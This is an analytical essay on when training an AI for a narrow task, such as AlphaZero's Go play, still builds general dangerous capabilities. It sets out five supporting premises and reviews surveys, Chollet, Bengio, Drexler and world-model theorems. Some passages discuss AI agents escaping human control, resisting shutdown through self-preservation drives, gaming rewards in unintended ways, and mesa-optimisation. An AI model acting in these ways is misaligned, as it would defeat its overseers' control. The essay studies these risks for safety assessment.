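# How researchers judge whether a narrow training objective builds general dangerous capabilities

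## The judgment and the premises it rests on

The narrowness claim is the judgment that an AI system trained for a given task lacks general dangerous capabilities. These are abilities, such as long-range planning, hacking or manipulation, that someone could use to cause serious harm in many settings. Developers rely on this claim, mostly without stating it, whenever they deploy a chess engine or a crop-disease classifier without the safety testing that large language models undergo. They are probably right about the chess engine, but the obvious reason, that it was trained to do only one simple thing, is also true of some very general systems.

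*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that was trained to win at Go by playing against itself, given only the rules and the result of each game. In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. OpenAI summed up the training as "a simple objective: predict the next word". Training on Go produced a program that could only play Go, while GPT-2's successors, whose training starts from the same objective as GPT-2's, became general assistants that write software, translate and tutor.

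### What the two objectives were

Both systems are neural networks: layers of connected nodes whose connection strengths, the weights, start out random. Training is the repeated adjustment of those weights, and the training objective is the quantity that the adjustment pushes up or down. AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. In detail it works like this. The network takes in a board position and puts out a list of move probabilities, p, and a single number, v, which is its forecast of the result. A search procedure uses both to try out continuations and arrives at a better list of move probabilities, π. After the game the result, z, is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training lowers the quantity

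l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term grows when the forecast was wrong, and the middle term grows when the network's move probabilities differ from the search's. The remaining term keeps the weights, θ, small. So the network that "learned to win" strictly learned to predict the outcome of a game and the search's move probabilities. Training a language model lowers −log p(next word), which is the middle term with the actual next word in place of the search's probabilities. Nobody could tell from these two formulas which system's successors would be used to draft contracts.

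The formulas leave out the training distribution, the data each system learned from. AlphaZero generated its own data and trained for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions each. That is close to three billion positions, counting any repeats, all of them Go boards. GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages. OpenAI explained the model's range by saying that text this varied contains demonstrations of many tasks, so the simple goal includes a little of each task.

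Turning such a model into an assistant takes further steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. Developers first train a network on enormous amounts of varied data (pretraining), which yields a base model. They then fine-tune it, training it further on more specific data, and often apply reinforcement learning with human preferences as the reward. Finally, they build software around the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The assistant's full objective therefore can no longer be stated in one line. The pretraining objective, however, has not changed since GPT-2 in 2019. According to the previous edition of the review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), GPT-2 could not reliably write a coherent paragraph or always count to ten. Abilities have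 since changed enormously under the same objective, so its wording cannot determine what a system will be able to do.

The same task can also be described in different ways. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a social media platform that uses a language model to translate messages. The model's use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (a token is a word or part of one), and each description makes the system look narrower than the last. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls it "misleading" to class language models as narrow on the grounds that they only predict words, because predicting text well requires so many different abilities.

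### What a system can do, and how widely

The narrowness claim is about capability, not propensity. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally define a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model that can break into computers but never does so unprompted still has the capability, and someone can ask it to do so. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), more capability consistently improves performance, whereas either too much or too little of a propensity can do damage.

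*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". For safety purposes, trying has to include good prompting, suitable tools and light further training, because a determined user would supply all of these. The definition is hard to apply to the Go network, whose only outputs are Go moves and a forecast. Its output format prevents it from writing a phishing email, whatever its weights contain. But an engineer can change that format, so the format is weak evidence about what the network learned.

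Narrow and general are also ends of a scale. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) ranks systems by how well they handle situations their developers did not prepare them for. The ranking runs from local generalisation, where the surprises are of a known kind, through broad generalisation to extreme generalisation. An influential 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues had only two classes of breadth, narrow and general, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replaced these classes with a series of levels. A level 1 system masters one task but cannot transfer the skill even to closely related ones. Level 2 covers a family of similar tasks, such as board games, level 3 covers several different domains, and level 5 covers everything people can do with their minds.

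People still disagree about whether to call large models narrow or general. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, holds that making models larger yields only "broader narrow intelligence", because their structure stays fixed and people still have to tune them. The label hardly matters for safety, because a system called narrow can still be broad enough to help with a cyberattack.

### The five premises

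If the one-line objective does not support the narrowness claim, something else must. Someone who believes the claim about a given system is relying on some or all of the following:

1. Data premise: the training distribution cannot teach skills beyond the task.
2. Solution premise: training finds a task-specific solution and not a general one.
3. Transfer premise: what the system learned does not carry over to dangerous tasks.
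4. Adaptation premise: prompting, tools or a little further training would not change that.
5. Domain premise: skill at the task itself is not dangerous.

The data premise looks strong for the Go program because its games contain no text, no people and no computers to break into. The premise would be false if the games still taught something more widely useful, for instance if the network had to learn general planning to beat an opponent that kept improving. It would also be false if the developers had mixed in other material, such as written commentary on famous games. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) relies on the same premise when it proposes using a limited dataset and a specific task to keep an agent's intelligence narrow, though it cautions that some risk would remain.

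The solution premise is about what the network's weights contain after training. A network could win at Go by storing a vast number of Go shapes and what usually follows from them. It could also, in principle, win by running a general-purpose procedure for looking ahead and applying it to Go, in which case the premise would be false. AlphaZero complicates this because its tree search is general-purpose, but Silver and colleagues programmed that search, and it needs the rules of the game to simulate anything. Whether the network itself learned a general-purpose procedure is still an open question.

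Transfer is how training on one task affects performance on another, and it can be positive, negative or nil. To disprove the transfer premise, someone would have to show that the Go-trained network does better at a dangerous task, such as planning a route through a company's computer network, than a network with the same architecture but random weights.

A network that shows no such advantage might still be a good starting point for further training. The Go network takes no prompts, so further training is the main test of the adaptation premise. The premise would be false if a short period of training on the dangerous task brought the Go network to a level that a fresh network reached only after far longer training. The comparison with a fresh network is needed because heavy retraining might turn a Go network into a good hacker without any help from what it learned in Go. AlphaZero, for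 example, started from random weights and overtook the strongest chess program after four hours of training on some 5,000 specialised chips.

The domain premise holds because a perfect Go move hurts nobody. It would be false if winning moves were themselves harmful, for example if a developer trained the same program on a simulated power grid and counted blackouts as wins.

If the data premise were certain, the solution and transfer premises would hardly be needed, because there would be no dangerous skill for training to find or for the system to carry elsewhere. Nobody is certain of it, so in practice each of these three premises can still support the judgment if another fails. The domain premise has no such backup, and if it fails, the system is dangerous however narrow it is. A developer also needs the adaptation premise, because capability includes whatever light adaptation would bring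 out.

All of this applies to everything that went into a system, including the parts its present owner did not build. A delivery company might fine-tune a large language model only to answer questions about parcels. The bot's training distribution would still include the pretraining text, however narrow the bot looks, so the data premise fails before the fine-tuning begins. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise defines general-purpose models to include those that developers have adapted to a narrower set of tasks.

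### A general algorithm, a general system, a dangerous system

AlphaZero also shows the difference between a general training algorithm and a general trained system, which people often confuse. Silver and colleagues ran one algorithm on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with the same network design and the same settings apart from the amount of random exploration. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, and in Go it beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games to 40. The algorithm is general, as the paper's title says. But the team trained a separate instance for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, points out that a trained shogi network does not play Go well.

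Careful writers make this mix-up too. Aguirre lists DeepMind's MuZero next to GPT-4 as an example of general-purpose AI in a table of AI types, though he remarks elsewhere in the same essay that a top chess program will generally do nothing but play chess. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero, and DeepMind trained both systems afresh for each game.

A training method can be reused in other domains even when the network it produced cannot. Google DeepMind (2026) describes AlphaProof, part of the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as a combination of language models with AlphaZero's learning and search algorithms. The Go network contributed nothing to AlphaProof. The five premises therefore concern only whether this Go network is harmless, not whether the method that produced it is.

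A system can be dangerous without being general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems, all now old, on several scales from 0 to 5. One scale is generality, and another is efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are.

| System | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (DeepMind's earlier Go program) | 1 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
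| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |

The car ranks below both language models on generality and above both on efficacy, because it acts directly on a street with people in it. The *International AI Safety Report* leaves narrow AI out of its scope because general-purpose AI has progressed fastest and its risks are less studied and understood. It describes narrow AI as capturing "a correspondingly very limited body of knowledge", which is close to the data premise. But limited knowledge can still be dangerous if it is knowledge of how to find a target, and the same passage lists biased hiring decisions, car crashes, harmful treatment recommendations and autonomous weapons among the things narrow AI can bring about.

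### What a wrong judgment costs

A developer who wrongly believes the narrowness claim releases a system with dangerous abilities that nobody has looked for, perhaps as a download that can't be recalled. Wrongly doubting the claim means using scarce staff time and computing power on a harmless system when another system needed them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these errors "twin pitfalls". Governments face a similar choice, called the evidence dilemma. Rules based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave a society unprepared.

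To weigh the two errors, let p be the probability that the claim is false, L the loss that testing would then prevent, and C the cost of the test. Testing is worthwhile when pL is greater than C. With invented figures, a test that costs $50,000 and could prevent a loss of $500 million is worth running whenever p exceeds one in 10,000. For a Go network, p may well be below that threshold. It would be hard to argue that p is that small for a system trained on a broad sample of the internet, whatever its objective.

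Blanket exclusions of narrow systems skip this estimate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concentrates on general-purpose AI and puts "narrow systems such as self-driving cars" out of scope, which is sensible for a research agenda but doesn't help a developer assess a particular system. The usual checks on narrow systems don't provide the estimate either. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), on the use of AI in policing, explains that such systems are comparatively easy to check because their builders define the task and the correct answers in advance, so training optimises accuracy directly. Even so, single-task tools have done harm in criminal justice. Accuracy tests also cover only the task. A Go program with an all-purpose planner hidden in its weights would pass all of them, and finding the planner would require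 testing the network on something other than Go.

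## What researchers say in interviews, surveys and published arguments

In the main surveys and interviews, AI researchers were not asked directly about the narrowness claim. Interviewers asked what people misunderstand about AI, whether very intelligent systems would get out of control, and what worries researchers most. A poll on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, was more relevant, but it was about large language models. The replies still show which reasons researchers give when they argue that AI is not dangerous, and some replies rely on one of the five premises.

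### Brittle systems, far from general

In 2016 Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and three colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of the questions. One question was how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 118 researchers answered it. Seventy-four replied to a follow-up question, "What do you think are the most important misunderstandings, if there are any?" One person sorted the replies into categories and another checked the sorting.

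In thirteen replies (18%), researchers said people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress. In ten (14%), they said people overestimate the state of the art in some other way, and in nine (12%), they said people underestimate how far AI is from generality and open-ended tasks. In five (7%), they said people wrongly believe AI will go outside its programming.

Grace (2017), on the AI Impacts blog, summed up the researchers' view of AI as "it often can't even do very slight variations on those things", where "those things" are the few tasks it does well. That sentence is her paraphrase of the first three categories above, which she merged because they seemed to her to express one view, though she called the merger a guess. At most 32 of the 74 replies belong to the merged group, since one reply could fall into several categories, and only nine are about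 generality itself.

The reply about slight variations relies on the transfer premise. If a system fails when its task changes slightly, it is unlikely to succeed at a distant and dangerous task. That was a reasonable inference about the systems of 2016, but it covers only what a system can do in its current form, so the adaptation premise needs separate support. The view of AI behind the reply is also outdated. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 50 years, but AI systems were proving famous open conjectures ten years later.

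The remark about programming relies on the solution premise because it assumes that a trained system contains only what its developers meant to put there. But developers set the weights only indirectly, by writing the training procedure.

The researchers were asked to list other people's errors, so they gave reasons for calm, and their answers don't show how many researchers found those reasons sufficient. Grace also suspected that some respondents had misjudged the disagreement by assuming that worried people expect dangerous AI soon, when many of those people only think it is worth preparing for decades in advance.

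A later version of the same reply comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society (AAAI, 2025). It surveyed its community for a study that ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and got 475 responses, 67% of them from academia and 19% from corporate research. About a fifth of respondents were students. Some 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at every kind of task. However, respondents chose which themes to answer. According to one chapter of the study, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, only 36% answered the questions on its theme, so the 76% may also rest on far fewer than 475 people.

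Doubt about scaling is closest to the solution premise, since it suggests that current training methods produce particular skills without an underlying general ability. It offers little reassurance about any given system, because a model can fall well short of AGI and still be able to break into a computer.

### Developers choose the objective and test the result

The most detailed record of how researchers reason comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, who interviewed 97 of them in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Gates chose 92 from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and five on recommendation. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains 11 of the interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes and for which participants were paid. Gates later recalled that usually fewer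 than 5% of the conference authors replied to the invitation, so the sample favoured friendly people with time to spare.

Gates presented two arguments to the interviewees, with a running example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Researchers were divided in much the same way on the second argument.

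Those who rejected the first argument often replied that nobody would design an objective that caused the problem, or that developers would test a system and catch faults before release. Others expected ordinary AI development to solve the problem, pointed out that people are imperfectly aligned with each other too, or thought perfect alignment was unnecessary. The most common replies to the second argument were that developers would not choose such an objective and that people or other AI systems would monitor the system.

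The reply about the objective is the closest thing in these studies to the narrowness claim, because on that view the choice of objective determines what the system becomes. It depends on the solution premise, here that training produces only what the objective describes. The history of GPT-2 and its successors counts against that premise. The interviewees were also discussing propensity, which is what a system would try to do, and an AI chief executive with a perfectly chosen objective would still be able to manipulate people.

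Testing is an alternative to the five premises, because a developer who can test well for dangerous capabilities doesn't need to assume that a system lacks them. But judging a system narrow usually means that nobody runs those tests, so a researcher can't cite testing as the reason for skipping it.

Among interviewees, 31% of those in reinforcement learning never called the first argument valid, compared with 62% of those in computer vision. Each group had only about 15 members, so the gap may be due to chance. It may also reflect experience, since people who train agents on rewards often see them earn the reward in unintended ways, which people who train image classifiers seldom see.

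Many of these answers were first reactions. Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Gates remarked that most of the conference authors had not thought much about the world 50 years ahead. During the conversation, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked had changed their minds about something. The counts are also rough, because one person assigned most of the labels and nobody checked them all.

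### AI as a tool

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey based on the Gates interviews. Severin Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 transcripts, then turned the nine leading ones into statements for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two thirds of them were academics. The ten or so safety researchers came mainly from an AI safety fellowship that Field also attended.

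| Statement | Agree (all) | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

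People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this cluster the "AI as a controllable tool" view and contrasts it with an "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view. People who hold the second view expect AI to have drives for self-preservation and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. The clusters are sets of answers linked by correlations of 0.25 or more. They don't measure how many people hold each view, and many respondents answered near the middle of the scale.

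Calling AI a tool supports none of the five premises. It is a claim about propensity, and a tool with no goals, such as a crowbar, can still be used to cause harm. The off switch, like testing, is a safeguard that someone might use after a system turned out to be dangerous.

In a written comment, one participant doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI but thought it quite possible to use AI tools where they do not belong, for example by letting a neural model control a vehicle directly. Someone with this view could accept the data, solution and transfer premises for a driving system and still reject the domain premise.

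Field also measured how well people knew the concept of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. This is one way a simple objective might lead to general and dangerous behaviour. The abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the concept, but in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The results also show that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

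Among those familiar with the concept, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field infers that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. The correlations are weak, between −0.19 and −0.30 for the three tool statements, and would look the same if people already worried about AI risk then read more of the literature. Recruiting safety researchers from a safety fellowship would also help produce these correlations.

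### Worry about the people who use AI

The largest of these surveys is *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026). The team invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, with a response rate of 7.6%. In the survey, 3,718 people wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted these answers by hand and gave each up to three labels.

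When researchers named their one greatest worry about AI, malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came to 4.0%, and existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, came to 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. The question's wording does not support much more than that, because a person who names misinformation as their greatest worry may be almost as worried about several other things.

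*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, shows how much the format matters. Each expert could pick three of 24 risks as top concerns for 2025 to 2030, so 12.5% of them would have picked an average risk. "Dangerous capabilities" was picked by 21.6%, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Neither study separated systems trained for one task from general ones.

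People who worry about misuse assume that the system can do something harmful and that a user can get it to do so. This amounts to rejecting the narrowness claim for a general model, or doubting the domain premise for a single-task system. One respondent in London's survey expressed the second doubt, dismissing rogue superintelligence and worrying about how people deploy "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit. Few respondents were that specific. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of responses, found in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that respondents often mentioned misuse without saying who would misuse what, so it is impossible to tell how many had narrow systems in mind.

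### Chollet: data can buy skill without generality

François Chollet, then at Google, made the best-known case for separating skill from generality in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and it is right to treat good chess as a sign of intelligence in humans. A machine can reach the same level without relying on such an ability, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge. Skill produced this way is no evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

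AI Impacts cites an estimate that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games of Go against itself, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, had probably played 50,000 in his life. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so by his measure Lee ranks higher despite losing, because he needed about a two-thousandth as many games.

Chollet also expects narrow solutions because optimising for one measure encourages shortcuts in everything that the measure leaves out. On the machine learning competition site Kaggle, winning models are often so specialised to the contest that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it. This directly supports the solution premise. His argument that a system can gain skill through a large amount of training is weaker support. It removes a reason to believe that a Go program is general but gives no reason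 to believe that it isn't, since a system that trained on a hundred million games could have picked up something general along the way.

The best reply is that training on enough data may produce generality as well as skill. Chollet makes an exception for tasks that consist of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks. Predicting the next word on millions of different web pages seems similar to such a task, since many pages contain patterns that a model has to learn as it reads. How a system acquired its skill also matters little for safety, because an AI that learned to hack very inefficiently, from a billion examples, can still hack.

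Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test for ability that a system can't easily gain from more training data. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Large language models did poorly on it for years. In December 2024 Chollet reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. He accepted this as a real advance in adapting to unfamiliar tasks, but said o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Later models have also done well on harder editions. Chollet still distinguishes skill from intelligence, but he concedes the point most relevant to the narrowness claim, that systems descended from next-word prediction can adapt to novelty.

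### Bengio: a narrow agent does not know enough to escape

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural network research, and his co-authors argue that an agent trained on a limited dataset for a specific task might be far better than any human at that task and still not know how to escape human control. To escape, it would need to know a good deal about the world outside its task, including the fact that people might stop it, what they would notice, and how the computers it runs on work. The limited dataset and specific task they propose would keep the agent from learning this.

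This is the most useful form of the data premise because it specifies which knowledge must be missing. A developer can search a dataset for text, computer code or records of human behaviour far more easily than they can prove that a network contains no general planner. Bengio and his co-authors do not offer it as a guarantee.

The argument is most open to criticism for its focus on the dataset, because agents also learn from what they do. An agent that starts out ignorant of its operators could learn about them during use if its actions affect them and it keeps learning, and an agent with web access can look things up. The protection therefore lasts only as long as the developer controls every source of information, including any tools a customer adds later, so the argument needs the adaptation premise as well. The protection also covers only one kind of harm, since an agent that could never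 plan an escape may still be useful to a person who wants to hurt someone.

Bengio has since put his main effort into another safeguard. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop what the same paper calls Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. Such a system would know a great deal, and its safety would depend on its propensities, specifically its lack of goals, rather than on limits to its knowledge.

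### Drexler: services in place of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2019) that a growing range of specialised services could give people superhuman abilities without one all-purpose agent. Each service would perform a bounded task with limited resources and then stop. Specialised systems could also automate the development of new services, since that work consists of tasks such as proposing designs, training models and testing them. He concluded that the collection of services could do anything a general agent could, while no part of the collection pursued long-range plans.

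Drexler's argument differs from the narrowness claim because it concerns what a system works towards and for how long, and does not rely on the data premise. He accepts that a service may need broad knowledge. One of his examples is translation, a bounded task that requires broad knowledge of the world because a translator has to understand what a text is about. A translation model that knows chemistry and computing may never act on that knowledge, but a user might still extract it.

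The strongest objection is the economic one that the essayist Gwern Branwen had already made in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that systems which choose their own actions will outperform those that only advise, so competition will push developers towards agents. A second difficulty, seen since 2019, is that developers often find it cheapest to build a specialised service by adapting a general model. The result, like the parcel company's chatbot, only appears narrow.

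Drexler has since adapted the proposal to language models. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023) he described arrangements in which some models propose plans, others criticise them, and people decide which to carry out, one bounded task at a time. The models may be very capable across a very broad range of tasks. The division of labour keeps them safe, but that protection is lost if somebody copies one of the models and runs it alone.

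## What theory says about when a task demands general abilities

The solution premise, that one task means one narrow solution, would be false for any task that no system can do well without a general ability. A theorem from 2025 shows that agents able to reach many different goals must contain a model of their environment, and less formal arguments describe the tasks for which training should produce a system that searches or plans. This work gives little reason to expect that training on a task like Go would produce real-world abilities, but the arguments about search weaken the premise.

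### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot become good at many goals without learning how its environment works. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action the agent takes in a state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. They define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the current state, and never randomises its actions.

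A goal is a state or action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined as sequences or alternatives, and the goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent takes the goal and what has happened so far as inputs and returns an action.

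An agent with failure rate δ reaches every goal of depth n or less with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's probability of success. If the best possible robot would reach a goal 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 reaches it at least 72% of the time.

The theorem states that, for n greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate of every P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

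For an outcome with an even chance (P = 0.5), the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that does a tenth as well as the best possible one must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. For rare events, the limit is looser relative to the event's probability. If P is 0.001, the permitted error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, which is more than P itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

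The proof works by giving the agent either-or choices. Suppose a robot must push a sticky door ten times, and each push has the same unknown probability of opening it. A tester offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can press button A before it starts pushing, in which case the door must open at most k times, or button B, in which case the door must open more than k times. The robot can't change the door's odds, so its choice shows which result is more likely given what it has learned. The tester starts with k at 0 and raises it until the robot switches from B to A.

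If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance of at most two openings in ten pushes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. The best possible robot therefore switches at k = 3, and the tester estimates the probability as 3/10. A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because pressing the worse button would reduce its chance of success too much. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4. Each push uses two sub-goals and the button uses one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, and depth 101 allows fifty pushes. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model without access to the robot's weights.

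Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. With questions at a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average. The researchers had built the agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment doesn't show that agents develop a model without being designed to.

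Their second theorem covers agents whose goals must be achieved at once by their first action. No procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the choices carry no information about them. A crop-disease classifier resembles this kind of agent because it only labels the picture it is given. The theorem implies that the classifier can perform well without a model, though it may still have one. The theorem is no reassurance about language models, even though pretraining scores them one word at a time. Their task is prediction, so the probabilities they output are already a model of text.

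### Weaker assumptions, and an objection

Real agents often randomise and seldom see everything around them. Santiago Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, δ has to be below one half, because an agent could reach δ = 0.5 on every either-or choice by tossing a coin, and the tester would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that far fewer goals are enough. For agents that don't randomise, the tester can use choices between two sequences, such as the door opening r times in a row or staying shut s times in a row. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

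The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains this by how little the test goals require. An optimal agent has to choose only its first action, and can then move at random until it has made all the required attempts. To choose, it needs only the probability of one transition and enough arithmetic to compare two bets. The result also depends on the goals referring to the true states. If they refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent may be optimal without knowing the true probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false. A recovered model is therefore evidence of what an agent has learned about its environment, but not of skill at planning.

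In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that no realistic agent has the uniform competence that the original theorem assumes. They prove that if an agent decides from the current state alone and is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 it does worse than δ allows on some deep enough goal. The original theorem is still true because it fixes a maximum depth, but such an agent can't satisfy the theorem's assumption at every depth.

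Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. Their method compares the agent's choices with the transition's true probability, so the tester has to know that probability beforehand. An agent can pass for a few transitions but have a completely wrong model of the rest. This matters for the narrowness claim because many tasks depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. An agent with a patchy model might still know the steps that matter for a break-in, so proving that its knowledge is uneven would not establish that it is safe.

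### What the theorem implies for a Go program

The theorem guarantees a model of the environment in which the agent reaches its goals, which for a Go agent is Go. AlphaZero doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, since its network takes in a position but no goal and always plays to win. A Go program that accepted varied instructions, such as taking one corner and then connecting two groups of stones, would come closer to meeting them. A tester could learn from its choices how moves change the position, including how its usual opponent replies, but nothing about people or computers.

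Go also shows that a world model may be simple and give little skill. The rules fit on a page and perfectly model what each move does to the board, but a beginner who has memorised them still plays badly.

Richens and colleagues nevertheless think their result might explain emergent capabilities, which appear without anyone training for them. Their proof uses only a small set of simple goals, but to do well at them an agent has to learn a world model that could, in principle, support planning for any other goal. Training on a few simple tasks might therefore supply the knowledge for many tasks the agent never practised. They add that world models can support social cognition and, with further assumptions, reasoning about causes and intentions.

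This is a good theoretical reason not to infer that an agent trained on only a few tasks has only a few abilities. But, as the paper acknowledges, the theorem proves only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. "Any other goal" also means any goal in the same environment. The unpractised abilities are all abilities at Go if the environment is a Go board, but they could include breaking into other computers if it is a computer with internet access.

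An agent that is competent at many goals in one environment may still fail in an altered version of it. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt on agents that adapt to changes in their environment. They conclude that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If a fault and a warning light always appear together, for example, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once an engineer rewires the light. The result lends some support to the transfer premise, since moving from Go to a computer network is a much larger change than rewiring a light.

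The theorem also supports the data premise, because it implies that an agent that has learned nothing about an environment can't have a low failure rate across all the multi-step goals there. A Go program that knows nothing about a bank's computers therefore can't reliably achieve a wide range of hacking goals on them. This is the mathematical counterpart of Bengio's argument that an agent needs knowledge of the world to escape. The reassurance is limited, because a single successful attack can do great harm even if the agent isn't reliable across many goals.

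### When training produces a system that searches

A model of Go is harmless, but a general procedure for searching through plans might be useful for other tasks. The theorem doesn't show whether training produces such a procedure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out conditions under which it might. In the paper's terms, a trained system is a mesa-optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Producing good results is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser, because the designer did the searching and the cap does none.

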